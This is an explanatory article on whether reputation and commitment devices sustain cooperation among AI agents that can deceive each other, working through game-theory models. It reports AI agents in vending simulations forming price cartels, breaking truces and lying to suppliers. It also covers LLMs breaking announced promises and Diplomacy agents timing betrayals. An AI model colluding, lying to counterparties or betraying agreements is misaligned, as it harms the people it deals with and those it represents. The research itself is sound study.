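# Cooperation among AI agents that can deceive each other: whether reputation and commitment devices work

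## Why agents cannot simply take each other's word

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, for example by writing emails, comparing offers and placing orders. Agents that work for different owners can often do better by making a deal than by acting alone, but any of them can agree to a deal and then ignore it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, offers two remedies. The first is repeated dealings and reputation, which penalize a liar later. The second is commitment devices, such as contracts and deposits, which either prevent an agent from breaking a promise or set a penalty in advance for doing so. Researchers have tried both on language-model agents, mostly in 2025 and 2026.

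An AI agent can propose an agreement and then break it, as happened in a July 2026 simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ran competing vending machines on a simulated San Francisco street for a simulated year. The agents could email one another, and all of them paid $1.50 for a bottle. According to the TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

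Opus's water sales then fell to zero overnight, according to the Ukrainian news report *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026). Opus sent Sol an angry email and then matched Sol's price of $2.14. Sol responded by reporting Opus to "management" and asking for a fine or a disqualification. Management was an email address that answered every complaint with the same noncommittal line and never stepped in. Across all the runs, though, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

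The arithmetic explains a good deal of this. A bottle sold at the agreed price earned 65 cents, and by giving up one of those cents an agent could take its neighbours' customers. (The deal was also a price cartel, and the people buying water were better off when it collapsed. Game theorists use "cooperate" from the players' point of view only, and the word carries no approval.)

### A promise in the Prisoner's Dilemma

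In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff in points to each player for every combination of actions. In the simple game below, two agents each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep to their deal (cooperate) or serve themselves at the other's expense (defect). With these payoffs, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each cell lists Agent A's points first.

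| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 2 points by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns A 1 point more whatever B does, which makes it what game theorists call a dominant action. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 point each, although both could have had 2 by cooperating.

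Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. If one agent alone switches to cooperating, its score drops from 1 point to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent can raise its score from 2 to 3 by defecting. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the simplest social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated.

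If the agents can talk first, B might write "I will cooperate". This message may change *p*, the probability A assigns to B cooperating. A expects 2*p* points from cooperating and 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* points from defecting, so defecting earns 1 point more for every value of *p*. A persuasive promise that raised *p* from 0.1 to 0.9 would raise A's expected score from either choice by 1.6 points, but A would still expect to gain 1 point by defecting.

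The message also probably shouldn't persuade A of anything. Economists call it cheap talk, meaning that sending it doesn't reduce the sender's payoff and binds nobody. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, propose two tests for a statement of intent. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants to make it when, and only when, it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. "I will cooperate" fails both tests. A's cooperation is worth 2 points to B whether B cooperates (2 instead of 0) or defects (3 instead of 1), so B would send the same message whether honest or lying. If A believes the message, B still earns one point more by defecting.

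By this reasoning, the two prisoners would do no better if they could talk, even though textbooks usually put them in separate cells. Farrell and Rabin concede in a footnote that real people playing for moderate stakes often behave as if they wanted to cooperate whenever the other side does. The payoffs in the table exclude that preference.

### Where talk is enough

In other games, players can coordinate just by talking. Farrell and Rabin imagine two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together at any of three good restaurants. Each gets 3 points if they choose the same one and 0 otherwise. When Susan says she is going to Eatery 2, Roberto can believe her. If he does, she wants to go there too, because a lie would leave her eating alone. Two software agents that have to settle on a common file format are in the same position.

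The stag hunt is a harder case. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. The message "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag gets 9 by doing the same and only 8 by hunting rabbits. But it is not self-signalling, because a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits also gains if the other hunts stag (8 instead of 7). The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that the message is not credible and changes nothing. Farrell and Rabin see the force of his argument but suspect that talking would still help a good deal, and theory alone does not settle who is right.

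Agents also talk about facts that only one of them knows, and the theory of cheap talk began with this case. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled an informed sender and a receiver whose action affects them both. They found that in equilibrium the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and that messages can convey more when the two sides' interests are closer.

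Suppose a seller's goods have a quality between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the seller wants the buyer to believe a figure 0.1 above the truth. (It does not want to exaggerate more than that, perhaps because a disappointed buyer sends the goods back.) The buyer can't rely on exact figures, because it would subtract 0.1, the seller would add another 0.1 to compensate, and so on. But the seller can credibly say whether the quality is "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high", meaning above it. The buyer then assumes the average of that range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A seller with goods of quality 0.25 wants the buyer to believe 0.35. Saying "low" misses that target by 0.2 and saying "high" misses it by 0.3, so the seller tells the truth. If the seller wanted to add 0.25 or more, no such pair of words would be credible.

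A seller who only wants the highest price will claim top quality whatever the goods are like, so a buyer who understands this learns nothing from the claim. Plenty of ordinary trade looks more like this than like the restaurant problem.

### What an agent can lie about

Sol lied about its own next action. Reputation and commitment devices both address this kind of lie, and both rely on somebody seeing the action that exposes it. A price on a vending machine, for example, is public. If the action stays hidden, the broken promise isn't added to anyone's record and no penalty clause takes effect.

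Lies about private facts are harder to catch. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 for a soda, then told a rival supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had requested from the first supplier but failed to get. The rival matched the invented price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model had in front of it, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Such lies particularly threaten contracts, because a contract can tie payments only to things someone can check. They also weaken reputation when the victim finds out late or never, as the rival supplier presumably did.

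An agent can also lie about what others have done. Such lies don't harm an agent that trusts only its own experience of a partner, but they directly undermine gossip and ratings, which are only as reliable as the agents who supply them. Even true reports can mislead. Sol's complaint to management that Opus had gone below the agreed price was true, but Sol had broken the deal first.

Reputation also depends on knowing who each agent is. An agent that can take a new name leaves its bad record behind, and an owner with many agents can have them praise one another. In the July vending test, the agents wrote under human pseudonyms and knew they were dealing with other models, but not which model was behind each name. False identities also make contracts less reliable if nobody can find the cheat afterwards. A deposit, which an agent puts up in advance and loses if its claim or promise proves false,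 should be less vulnerable to this problem because someone else already holds the money.

An agent can deceive by staying silent as well as by lying, but researchers test for this much less often. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026) surveys 50 benchmarks and finds that all of them test whether models state falsehoods, but only 18% test whether models withhold something true.

### How a language model becomes a player

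Most of the evidence on these questions comes from games that researchers write into a model's prompt. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical set-up. The model reads that it is an agent in a strategic game, then the rules and payoffs, then the sentence "Your goal is to maximize your final payout." Next it reads which actions it and the other players have publicly announced. It then gives its actual action, with brief reasoning. Breaking its promise has no consequence beyond the payoffs. The researchers put each situation to each model five times and took the most common answer.

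The researchers tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They counted any gap between announcement and action as a broken promise, and found such gaps in more than half of the scenarios. But they wrote the announcements themselves, so that all models would face identical choices, and a model that departs from a promise someone else wrote for it is not clearly lying. Shi's thesis, which includes this experiment, also covers ten-round games in which the model first writes a private plan, then writes its own public announcement, and then acts. The plan shows whether the model already intended to break its promise when it made it.

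Such games are useful because the experimenter knows every payoff, can work out exactly who gained from a lie, and can change one thing at a time. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Granite 3.3, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5) play ten-round games with and without a one-sentence message before each move. They showed the models the payoffs but left out the name of the game, a sensible precaution because the models were surely trained on text about the Prisoner's Dilemma. The messages changed no payoff, yet they raised the share of cooperative moves by 18 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game. The one-shot argument above does not rule out this result, since these agents met again, but it gives little reason to expect it.

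In the same experiment, Qwen switched to the other action in 94% of the possible cases when there were no messages. It kept alternating even in a game where cooperating is the dominant action, so there is no dilemma. The alternation did not come from weighing payoffs, and a cooperation rate from a model of this size may reflect such quirks as much as the incentives under study.

Results from games are even harder to apply to deployed agents. A company's purchasing agent has no payoff table, may never be told to maximise its own score, and need not announce anything. Shi's thesis describes an experiment meant to remove these features of games. Four agents, all running GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort, gathered resources in a simulated world and could write to one another freely. They still deceived, but when they planned to, they mostly did so by keeping quiet. Depending on the agents' goals,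 an agent sent no deceptive message in 61% to 93% of the rounds where it had planned to deceive. A test that only compares announcements with actions would have missed this.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), Claude-powered agents traded books on behalf of employees at six offices. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. Experiments that give agents a payoff table avoid this problem, because the table specifies what each outcome is worth. In reruns with other models and instructions, the choice of model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did.

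A finding about one model's promises may also be a poor guide to the next version's behavior, or even to the same model's honesty on other subjects. According to Andon Labs, Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games. Its successor Opus 5.5, tested by September, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, but it kept lying to suppliers.

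In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, something has to outweigh the 1 point an agent gains by defecting, and researchers disagree about what that should be. Some rely on reputation, because an agent that cheats now will lose more from wary partners later than it gained by cheating. Others favour commitment devices, which the parties set up beforehand to make breaking the deal impossible or worse for the agent than keeping it. A third group thinks developers should instead build agents that keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it and nobody would punish them.

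## The case for repeated dealings and reputation

Suppose the two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma may meet again. After each round, they play another with probability δ (the continuation probability), so neither knows which round will be the last. Both follow a rule that game theorists call grim trigger. They cooperate until one of them defects, and then both defect in every later round.

An agent that keeps cooperating with such a partner earns 2 points a round. It plays the first round for certain, the second with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on, so its expected total is

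2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

If it defects in the first round, it gets 3 points at once. After that its partner always defects, the best it can do is defect as well, and it earns 1 point in each later round:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. Defecting gains an agent 1 point now but loses it 1 point in every later round, so it is better only if the expected number of later rounds is less than one. With δ at 0.9, cooperating earns 20 points and defecting 12. With δ at 0.3, cooperating earns about 2.9 and defecting about 3.4. If defecting against a cooperator earned 4 points instead of 3, the threshold for δ would rise to 2/3.

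This remedy is appealing because it requires no court, no contract, and no agent that is honest by nature. Each agent only has to care about the points it will earn later. The threat to defect is also credible, because once each agent expects the other to defect, defecting is its best reply.

But the punishment has to be large enough to deter cheating. In the vending-machine simulation, Opus only matched Sol's lower price, so if prices had stayed there, Sol would have earned just one cent less per bottle. The equivalent of grim trigger would have been for Opus to drop its price to $1.50, the cost of a bottle.

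### Many equilibria, some of them bad

Grim trigger is one instance of a general result, which theorists call the folk theorem because it circulated among them before anyone published it. James Friedman proved a version in 1971, and Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) restate it in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. If the players care enough about the future, they can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than some equilibrium of the one-shot game. They do so by agreeing to play that equilibrium forever once anyone deviates.

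Fudenberg and Maskin then prove a stronger theorem, in which two sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each more than its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. With three or more players, the payoffs must also meet a technical condition that lets the group reward whoever carries out a punishment. Players punish a deviation for a fixed number of rounds, and a player that fails to do its part in punishing becomes a target itself. The stronger theorem adds no new outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the minimax payoff there is 1, the same as mutual defection.

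The theorem's weakness is that it permits many outcomes besides steady mutual cooperation. Permanent defection is an equilibrium at every value of δ, since an agent that expects its partner to defect whatever happens gains nothing by cooperating. Lopsided deals can also be equilibria. Suppose B defects in every third round and A always cooperates. A averages 1.33 points a round and B averages 2.33. Both get more than the 1 point a round they would get from mutual defection, so they can continue indefinitely if they are patient enough. When δ is below the threshold of 1/2, the players defect in every round of every equilibrium of this game, as they do in a Prisoner's Dilemma given by Fudenberg and Maskin.

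What repetition changes is easier to see if each agent picks a rule for the whole encounter. These are the expected totals for δ = 0.9, with A's listed first:

| | B plays grim trigger | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays grim trigger** | 20, 20 | 9, 12 |
| **A always defects** | 12, 9 | 10, 10 |

This is a stag hunt. The promise "I will cooperate as long as you do" now passes one of Farrell and Rabin's two tests. If the partner believes the promise, the agent gets 20 points by keeping it and 12 by breaking it. The promise still fails the other test, because an agent that plans to defect throughout also prefers a trusting partner (12 points instead of 10). Talk may now help, but how much depends on whether Aumann is right or Farrell and Rabin are, which theory left open.

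Agents that can talk before a game can also talk after a defection, and this weakens grim trigger. Once one agent has cheated, both would gain by agreeing to forget about it, so the threat of punishment does little to deter an agent that foresees this. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, compare this to a parent who threatens never to believe a child again but does not really want to follow through.

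In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players can avoid this problem by making the cheat do penance. For one round the cheat cooperates while the victim defects, and then both go back to cooperating. The victim earns 3 points in that round, so it has no reason to waive the punishment. The cheat gains 1 point by defecting and loses 2 in the next round, if there is one, so cheating brings no net gain as long as 2δ ≥ 1, which gives the same threshold of 1/2. Refusing the penance doesn't help the cheat either, since it would gain 1 point now and face the same penance a round later.

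Lies about private facts are harder to deal with. Kivinen and Kuzmics model repeated dealings between an expert who alone knows the facts and a decision-maker who acts on the expert's word. The truth comes out after each decision. The decision-maker could threaten never to listen again after a lie, but ignoring the expert hurts both of them, so they would renegotiate. In every arrangement that survives renegotiation, the decision-maker gets distinctly less than the full value of the expert's knowledge. One way to keep the expert truthful is to act partly in the expert's favour. For instance, a buyer might have to pay an honest seller a premium, or sometimes take goods that are not quite what it wanted. When Kivinen and Kuzmics apply this to Crawford and Sobel's set-up, the decision-maker does worse the more biased the expert is.

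### Making the broken word the offence

An agent playing grim trigger punishes any defection, whatever its partner said beforehand. Agents can instead punish broken announcements. Suppose each agent announces its move before every round, and its partner stops cooperating for good if the move ever differs from the announcement. An agent that wants to defect can announce it, in which case its partner defects too and there is nobody to exploit, or it can lie, which earns it 3 points but permanently ends its partner's cooperation.

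*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) presents an early theory of this kind. In it, an agent must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and can judge the other's reliability only by its conduct. A speaker becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Sobel took this as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts. He also described situations in which an agent gains by exploiting its good reputation. An agent with hostile aims therefore has reason to be truthful for a while, so a spotless record is only partial evidence of good intentions.

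A reputation for honesty can be worth more than a reputation for always doing the same thing. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) illustrates this with a firm that sells to a stream of customers, each of whom buys once. High quality is cheap to produce on some days and expensive on others, and only the firm knows which. On a cheap day, the firm earns 1 by delivering high quality to a customer who trusts it. On an expensive day, it does best to admit that quality will be low, and earns 0. If 80% of days are cheap, a firm that customers believe averages 0.8. If customers instead expect high quality every day and abandon the firm after one lapse, it has to deliver on expensive days too, at a loss of 1 each time, and averages 0.6.

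Customers in this model see only whether the firm kept each past promise. They don't need to know what it promised or why. Two agents could keep a similarly small record without having to foresee and write down every circumstance, as they would have to in a contract.

Being honest does not guarantee a reputation for honesty. Fudenberg and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which customers take any promise of high quality as a sign that the firm is a liar. An honest firm then promises only low quality, earns nothing and never gets the chance to prove the customers wrong. This equilibrium disappears if customers believe that the firm occasionally has no choice about quality, perhaps because a contractor is too ill to do good work or because an inspection rules out bad work. Honest firms then make every kind of announcement from time to time, including promises of high quality. If a customer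 disbelieves such a promise, the firm can keep it anyway, which gives later customers evidence of its honesty. The distrust can therefore last for only a limited number of rounds. If the firm can deliver only high quality on 1% of days and only low quality on another 1%, a sufficiently patient firm can count on a payoff of about 0.78 in every equilibrium.

### What a known last round does

All of this depends on the agents having future dealings to protect. Suppose two agents know they will play exactly ten rounds. In round ten, defecting can't harm later cooperation, so both defect. In round nine, both know they will defect in round ten whatever happens now, so they have no reason to cooperate then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect from the start. Each agent ends up with 10 points when both could have had 20. An agent buying supplies is in this position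 if both sides know the contract will end on 31 December.

For this reason experimenters often end a repeated game at random. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *CoopEval* that rational cooperation depends crucially on players not knowing when the repetition ends. Their Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as the one here. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation can return even when the number of rounds is just short of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

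People often cooperate for much of a game with a fixed end, which seems irrational by the argument above. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed that a little doubt about the other player is enough to explain it. In their model, one player, Column, believes there is a small probability *q* that the other, Row, can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Column's previous move.

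If Row is in fact purely selfish, its first defection against a cooperating partner reveals this, and both players then defect until the end. As long as Row copies tit-for-tat, Column cannot distinguish it from a real tit-for-tat player. So when many rounds remain, a selfish Row copies tit-for-tat. Column also gains by cooperating, even if it strongly suspects that Row is selfish, because defecting would end a pretence that benefits Column too.

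The proof includes an estimate of how long cooperation lasts. With mutual defection scored as 0, mutual cooperation is worth 1 point a round. A selfish Row that defects now gets at most 2 points and nothing afterwards. If it cooperates, it risks losing 1 point now, but with *n* rounds left, counting the current one, it can expect at least *q*(*n* − 2) − 5 points from later rounds. Cooperating is therefore better when more than 8/*q* + 2 rounds remain. For a 10% chance of tit-for-tat, that is 82 rounds. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the two would cooperate for at least the first 900 or so, provided they don't settle on an equilibrium when another would be better for both. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are not tight, so cooperation may well last longer.

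Row's doubt about what Column knows can be enough to keep both players cooperating. Column may know that Row is selfish, but if Row isn't sure that Column knows, Row keeps pretending to be unselfish and Column pretends to believe it.

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model on human players in the laboratory and concluded that it appeared to predict behaviour well. But whether the model predicts cooperation depends on what the players doubt about each other. If Column suspects that Row enjoys mutual cooperation, while everybody knows that Column doesn't, both defect throughout. If each suspects this of the other, cooperation becomes possible but not certain. Fudenberg and Maskin show that with the right sort of small doubt about a player's rationality, a long finite game can produce almost any outcome that the folk theorem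 allows.

### Partners who may never meet again

In a large market, two agents may deal with each other only once, so neither can punish the other later and someone else has to. Direct reciprocity means cooperating with a partner because of how it treated you, while indirect reciprocity means cooperating because of how it treated others. Indirect reciprocity requires a reputation system, which is some way for agents to learn about a partner's past.

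Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, built the standard model of cooperation through reputation. Their simulation randomly pairs a donor with a recipient. The donor can give up an amount *c* of its own payoff to raise the recipient's by a larger amount *b*. Every player starts with a score of 0, gains a point for helping and loses one for refusing, and each donor helps only recipients whose score meets the donor's own minimum. After each generation, players leave offspring in proportion to their total payoff. One run had 100 players, *b* ten times as large as *c*, and about two and a half encounters per player in each generation. After 166 generations, all the players in that run used the same strategy, which was to help anyone with a score of 0 or more.

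An agent that refuses to help saves *c*. It also loses *b* the next time it needs help, but only if the next donor knows its record. If the donor knows the record with probability *q*, helping can benefit the agent only when *qb* > *c*, that is, when *q* > *c*/*b*. Nowak and Sigmund prove that this condition is necessary for stable cooperation in a simplified version of their model.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point (*c*) and gives its partner 2 (*b*), so for reputation to sustain cooperation, agents must know more than half of their partners' records. Nowak and Sigmund also calculate that the average number of rounds must exceed (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*), where *q* is the share of records that agents know. For these payoffs, the threshold is 3 rounds if agents know every record, 5 if they know three quarters and 11 if they know 60%. More rounds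 can therefore make up for poorer information, as long as agents know more than half of the records.

Cooperation is also harder to sustain in larger groups. When about ten random bystanders saw each encounter, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. If its entries were true, a public ledger would remove this obstacle for software agents by letting the whole group see every encounter.

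Cooperation in these simulations also didn't last. Once everyone cooperates, players who help indiscriminately do just as well as players who check scores, and their numbers drift upwards. When there are enough of them, defectors exploit them and spread, until players who check scores drive the defectors out and the cycle begins again. Tewolde and colleagues call the indiscriminate helpers second-order free riders, because they leave punishing defectors to others.

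Nowak and Sigmund themselves point out another flaw in image scoring. A player who refuses to help a known cheat loses a point, because the score records only whether a player helped, not whom. In the vending-machine case, Opus's price cut would count as an offence just like Sol's, though Opus was responding to a broken deal. Errors make this worse, because when a player means to help but fails by accident, others refuse to help it, lose points for refusing, and are then refused themselves. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* recounts that later theorists found image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once such errors occur.

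A fairer rule also takes the recipient's reputation into account. In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined every rule based only on the donor's reputation, the recipient's reputation and the act, with each reputation either good or bad. Each rule labels the donor good or bad in eight possible cases, which allows 256 variations, and specifies whether to help in four cases, which allows 16, for a total of 4,096 combinations. According to *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, only eight of these sustain cooperation against unconditional defectors and against rare users of any other strategy, even when players make mistakes and the recipient gains only slightly more than the donor loses.

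Theorists call these rules the leading eight. Under all of them, a player who helps a good partner is good and a player who refuses a good partner is bad. A good player who refuses a bad partner stays good, so punishing a cheat no longer damages the punisher's reputation.

To apply such a rule to Opus, an observer needs to know that Sol was already in bad standing, which depends on the standing of whoever Sol had cheated. Tewolde and colleagues report no consensus on how far back a record should go. Simple scores seem to fit human behaviour better, but longer histories are better in theory because they expose second-order free riders. People also don't seem to judge as the theory requires. In *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020), participants judged descriptions of everyday situations and rated refusing to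 help a bad person as neither good nor bad.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone agrees on who is good. If observers see different things or make separate mistakes, one disagreement can lead to others, because a punishment that looks justified to one observer looks like an offence to another. Scores with more than two levels can help here (*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*).

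An agent may also fail to learn that its reputation matters. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a donation game against fixed populations that judged them by rules adapted from the leading eight. Four existing learning methods ended up treating every partner the same whenever the task required telling partners apart. The link between helping someone now and receiving help from a stranger later was too indirect for them to learn by trial and error. A method that traced the effect of each act through the other agents' judgements achieved 99% of the score for full cooperation. Experiments with gossip and public records test how much it helps a language model to have already read about reputation.

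### Punishing broken deals in Diplomacy

Before researchers turned to language models, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) tested the argument on a large scale with the board game Diplomacy, in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*. Seven players fight over a map of Europe. They negotiate before each turn, then all reveal their moves at once, and the rules don't oblige them to keep their agreements. The team started with neural networks that had learned to play without talking, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. They added algorithms for making deals in a formal notation. One protocol let two players agree only not to attack each other for a turn, while the other let them agree on each other's exact moves.

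Agents that made deals and always kept them won up to 56% more often than agents that didn't communicate with the peace deals, and up to 2.49 times as often with the exact ones. The researchers then introduced agents that accepted deals, assumed their partners would comply, and picked the best move on that assumption, even if it broke the deal. These deviators won two to three times as often as the agents that kept their word.

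The next agents responded to broken deals. One kind refused all further deals with the offender until the end of the game, which cut the deviators' advantage considerably and sometimes reversed it. Another kind, the sanctioning agents, normally picked moves to raise their own chance of winning, but after a betrayal they maximised their own chance minus the offender's for the rest of the game. Deviators won much less often than sanctioning agents when sanctioning agents were in the majority.

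But a deviator might wait for a good time to break a deal. Kramár and colleagues built an agent that kept every deal until the immediate gain from betrayal was large enough and the other players' ability to retaliate was small enough. They tuned both thresholds over tens of thousands of games against six sanctioning agents. The best version kept 99.8% of its peace deals and 99.7% of its exact deals, and won only 1.7% and 1.0% more often than its opponents, respectively. When it broke a deal, it did so late, on average at turn 82 of 101 with peace deals and turn 93 of 110 with exact deals, and it then won slightly more than half of those games.

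This is good evidence that the prospect of punishment can keep a selfish agent almost entirely honest, in a game far too complex to solve on paper. The late betrayals also fit the last-round argument, since agents have less to fear as the end approaches and rivals weaken. But the programmers designed the sanctioning agents to retaliate. Punishing others hurts an agent's own results, and Kramár and colleagues found that such a population is only near an equilibrium, since its members could gain a little by breaking deals themselves or by leaving the punishing to others. They suggest that reputation systems or repeated play against the same opponents might help. In these experiments, agents did not retaliate for betrayals in earlier games.

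### Horizon, identity and information

A deviator in Diplomacy has to finish the game under the same identity, visible to the players it betrayed. Many software agents will be less constrained. An agent that an owner starts for a single purchase and then shuts down has no later rounds of its own. Its owner may have many, so the record has to follow the owner. A record can also become outdated when the owner switches to a newer model, as Opus 5's record of price-fixing did with Opus 5.5.

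If partners trust newcomers, an agent that can freely change its name can defect in every round and earn 3/(1 − δ). For any value of δ, this is more than the 2/(1 − δ) it would earn by cooperating honestly. Partners can protect themselves by distrusting newcomers, but this also hurts honest newcomers.

Finally, other agents have to find out about a defection. The grim-trigger calculation assumes that a partner always notices one. If the partner notices only with probability *m*, the cheat still gains 1 point now but can expect to lose only *m* points in each later round, so cooperation requires δ ≥ 1/(1 + *m*). If defections are always noticed, this threshold is 1/2, as before, and the agents need an average of two rounds together. If one in ten is noticed, δ must be at least 0.91, or an average of 11 rounds. Invented facts about costs or quality are probably closer to the second case. Reports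 from other agents may not help, because they too are cheap talk unless something penalizes lying in them.

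## The case for binding commitments

Two agents that deal with each other only once can't punish a lie in later rounds. A commitment device can still work because, before either acts, it changes what they can do or what they stand to lose. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up some of their options. He pointed out that companies have a legal right to be sued. Without it, a company would struggle to borrow money, because lenders would have little reason to trust its promise to repay.

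Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that people can start and terminate AI agents at will, so an agent may lack the stable reputation that long-term reciprocity requires. They are particularly concerned with deals in which one side pays early and the other delivers late, such as paying a builder for a house that will take more than a year to finish. If nothing enforces such a deal, they argue, the builder's assurances are only cheap talk.

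A commitment device can bind an agent only if the partner can see its terms, since a secret commitment gives the partner no reason to act differently. Someone must also be able to check whether the agent kept to the terms, and the agent must be unable to withdraw quietly once its partner has begun to rely on the commitment. Theorists disagree about how much visibility matters. Kalai and colleagues cite one argument that hiring a delegate in secret cannot really change a game's equilibrium, and another that it can change the payoffs drastically under a stricter definition of equilibrium.

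### Why the promise has to be conditional

Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, A binds itself to cooperate whatever B does. B then earns 3 points by defecting and 2 by cooperating, so it defects. A gets 0, but would have gotten 1 without the commitment. If both agents bound themselves this way, they would get 2 each, but neither has a reason to, because an agent whose partner is already bound does better by staying free to defect.

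A's commitment should therefore depend on B. The obvious wording, "I will do whatever you do", has a logical problem when both agents move at once. If both commit to match each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their promises. If one commits to match and the other to do the opposite, no pair of moves fits. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two shops that each advertise a price $50 below the other's. They solve the problem by making each commitment depend on the other side's *commitment* rather than the resulting move. "We will meet any price our competitor posts" works because the posted price is a fixed piece of text.

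If every machine in the vending-machine simulation had automatically matched the lowest price on the street, Sol's cut to $2.14 would have won it no customers and earned it a cent less on every bottle. Kalai and colleagues note that price-matching clauses can make charging the monopoly price a dominant strategy for all sellers.

### Deposits and compensation

Suppose each agent gives a deposit of 1.5 points to an escrow holder, a third party that returns the money unless the agent defects. The payoffs become:

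| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

With the deposit, agent A earns half a point more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever agent B does. Any deposit above 1 point makes cooperating the better choice, because defecting would otherwise gain an agent exactly 1 point. Neither agent needs to trust the other or care about the future.

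However, an agent that pays in alone has in effect made an unconditional commitment. It will cooperate to save its deposit, and its partner, with nothing at stake, will defect. The escrow holder should therefore return the money at once unless both agents pay. Paying in is then safe, because an agent that pays gets 2 points if its partner pays too, and otherwise the same 1 point as before.

A contract can instead require a lone defector to compensate its victim. If the payment is 1.5 points, the defector keeps 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and the victim also ends up with 1.5, while mutual cooperation still gives each agent 2 and mutual defection 1. Cooperating is again better by half a point whatever the partner does, and any payment above 1 point would also make it the better choice. Nobody has to lock up money beforehand, but unlike with a deposit, somebody has to collect the payment afterwards from an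 agent that may have no money or may no longer exist.

Agents can also offer rewards for cooperating. In *Penalties and Rewards As Inducements To Cooperate*, Qin (2005) calculates how large penalties and rewards must be to make players cooperate, and divides Prisoner's Dilemmas into four classes according to which of the two can induce cooperation. A device that works with one set of payoffs may therefore fail with another.

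A deposit is especially useful when the agents know which round will be the last. In a ten-round game, the backward reasoning described earlier leads both agents to defect throughout and earn 10 points each. Suppose instead that each agent puts up a single deposit of slightly more than 1 point, which it forfeits if it is the first to defect, and that after a first defection both defect for the rest of the game. Defecting in round ten gains 1 point but loses the deposit, so neither agent does it. Defecting earlier is worse because it also ends cooperation in the remaining rounds, so the deposit only has to exceed the gain from defecting in the last round. Both agents cooperate for all ten rounds and earn 20 points each.

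### Letting a mediator play

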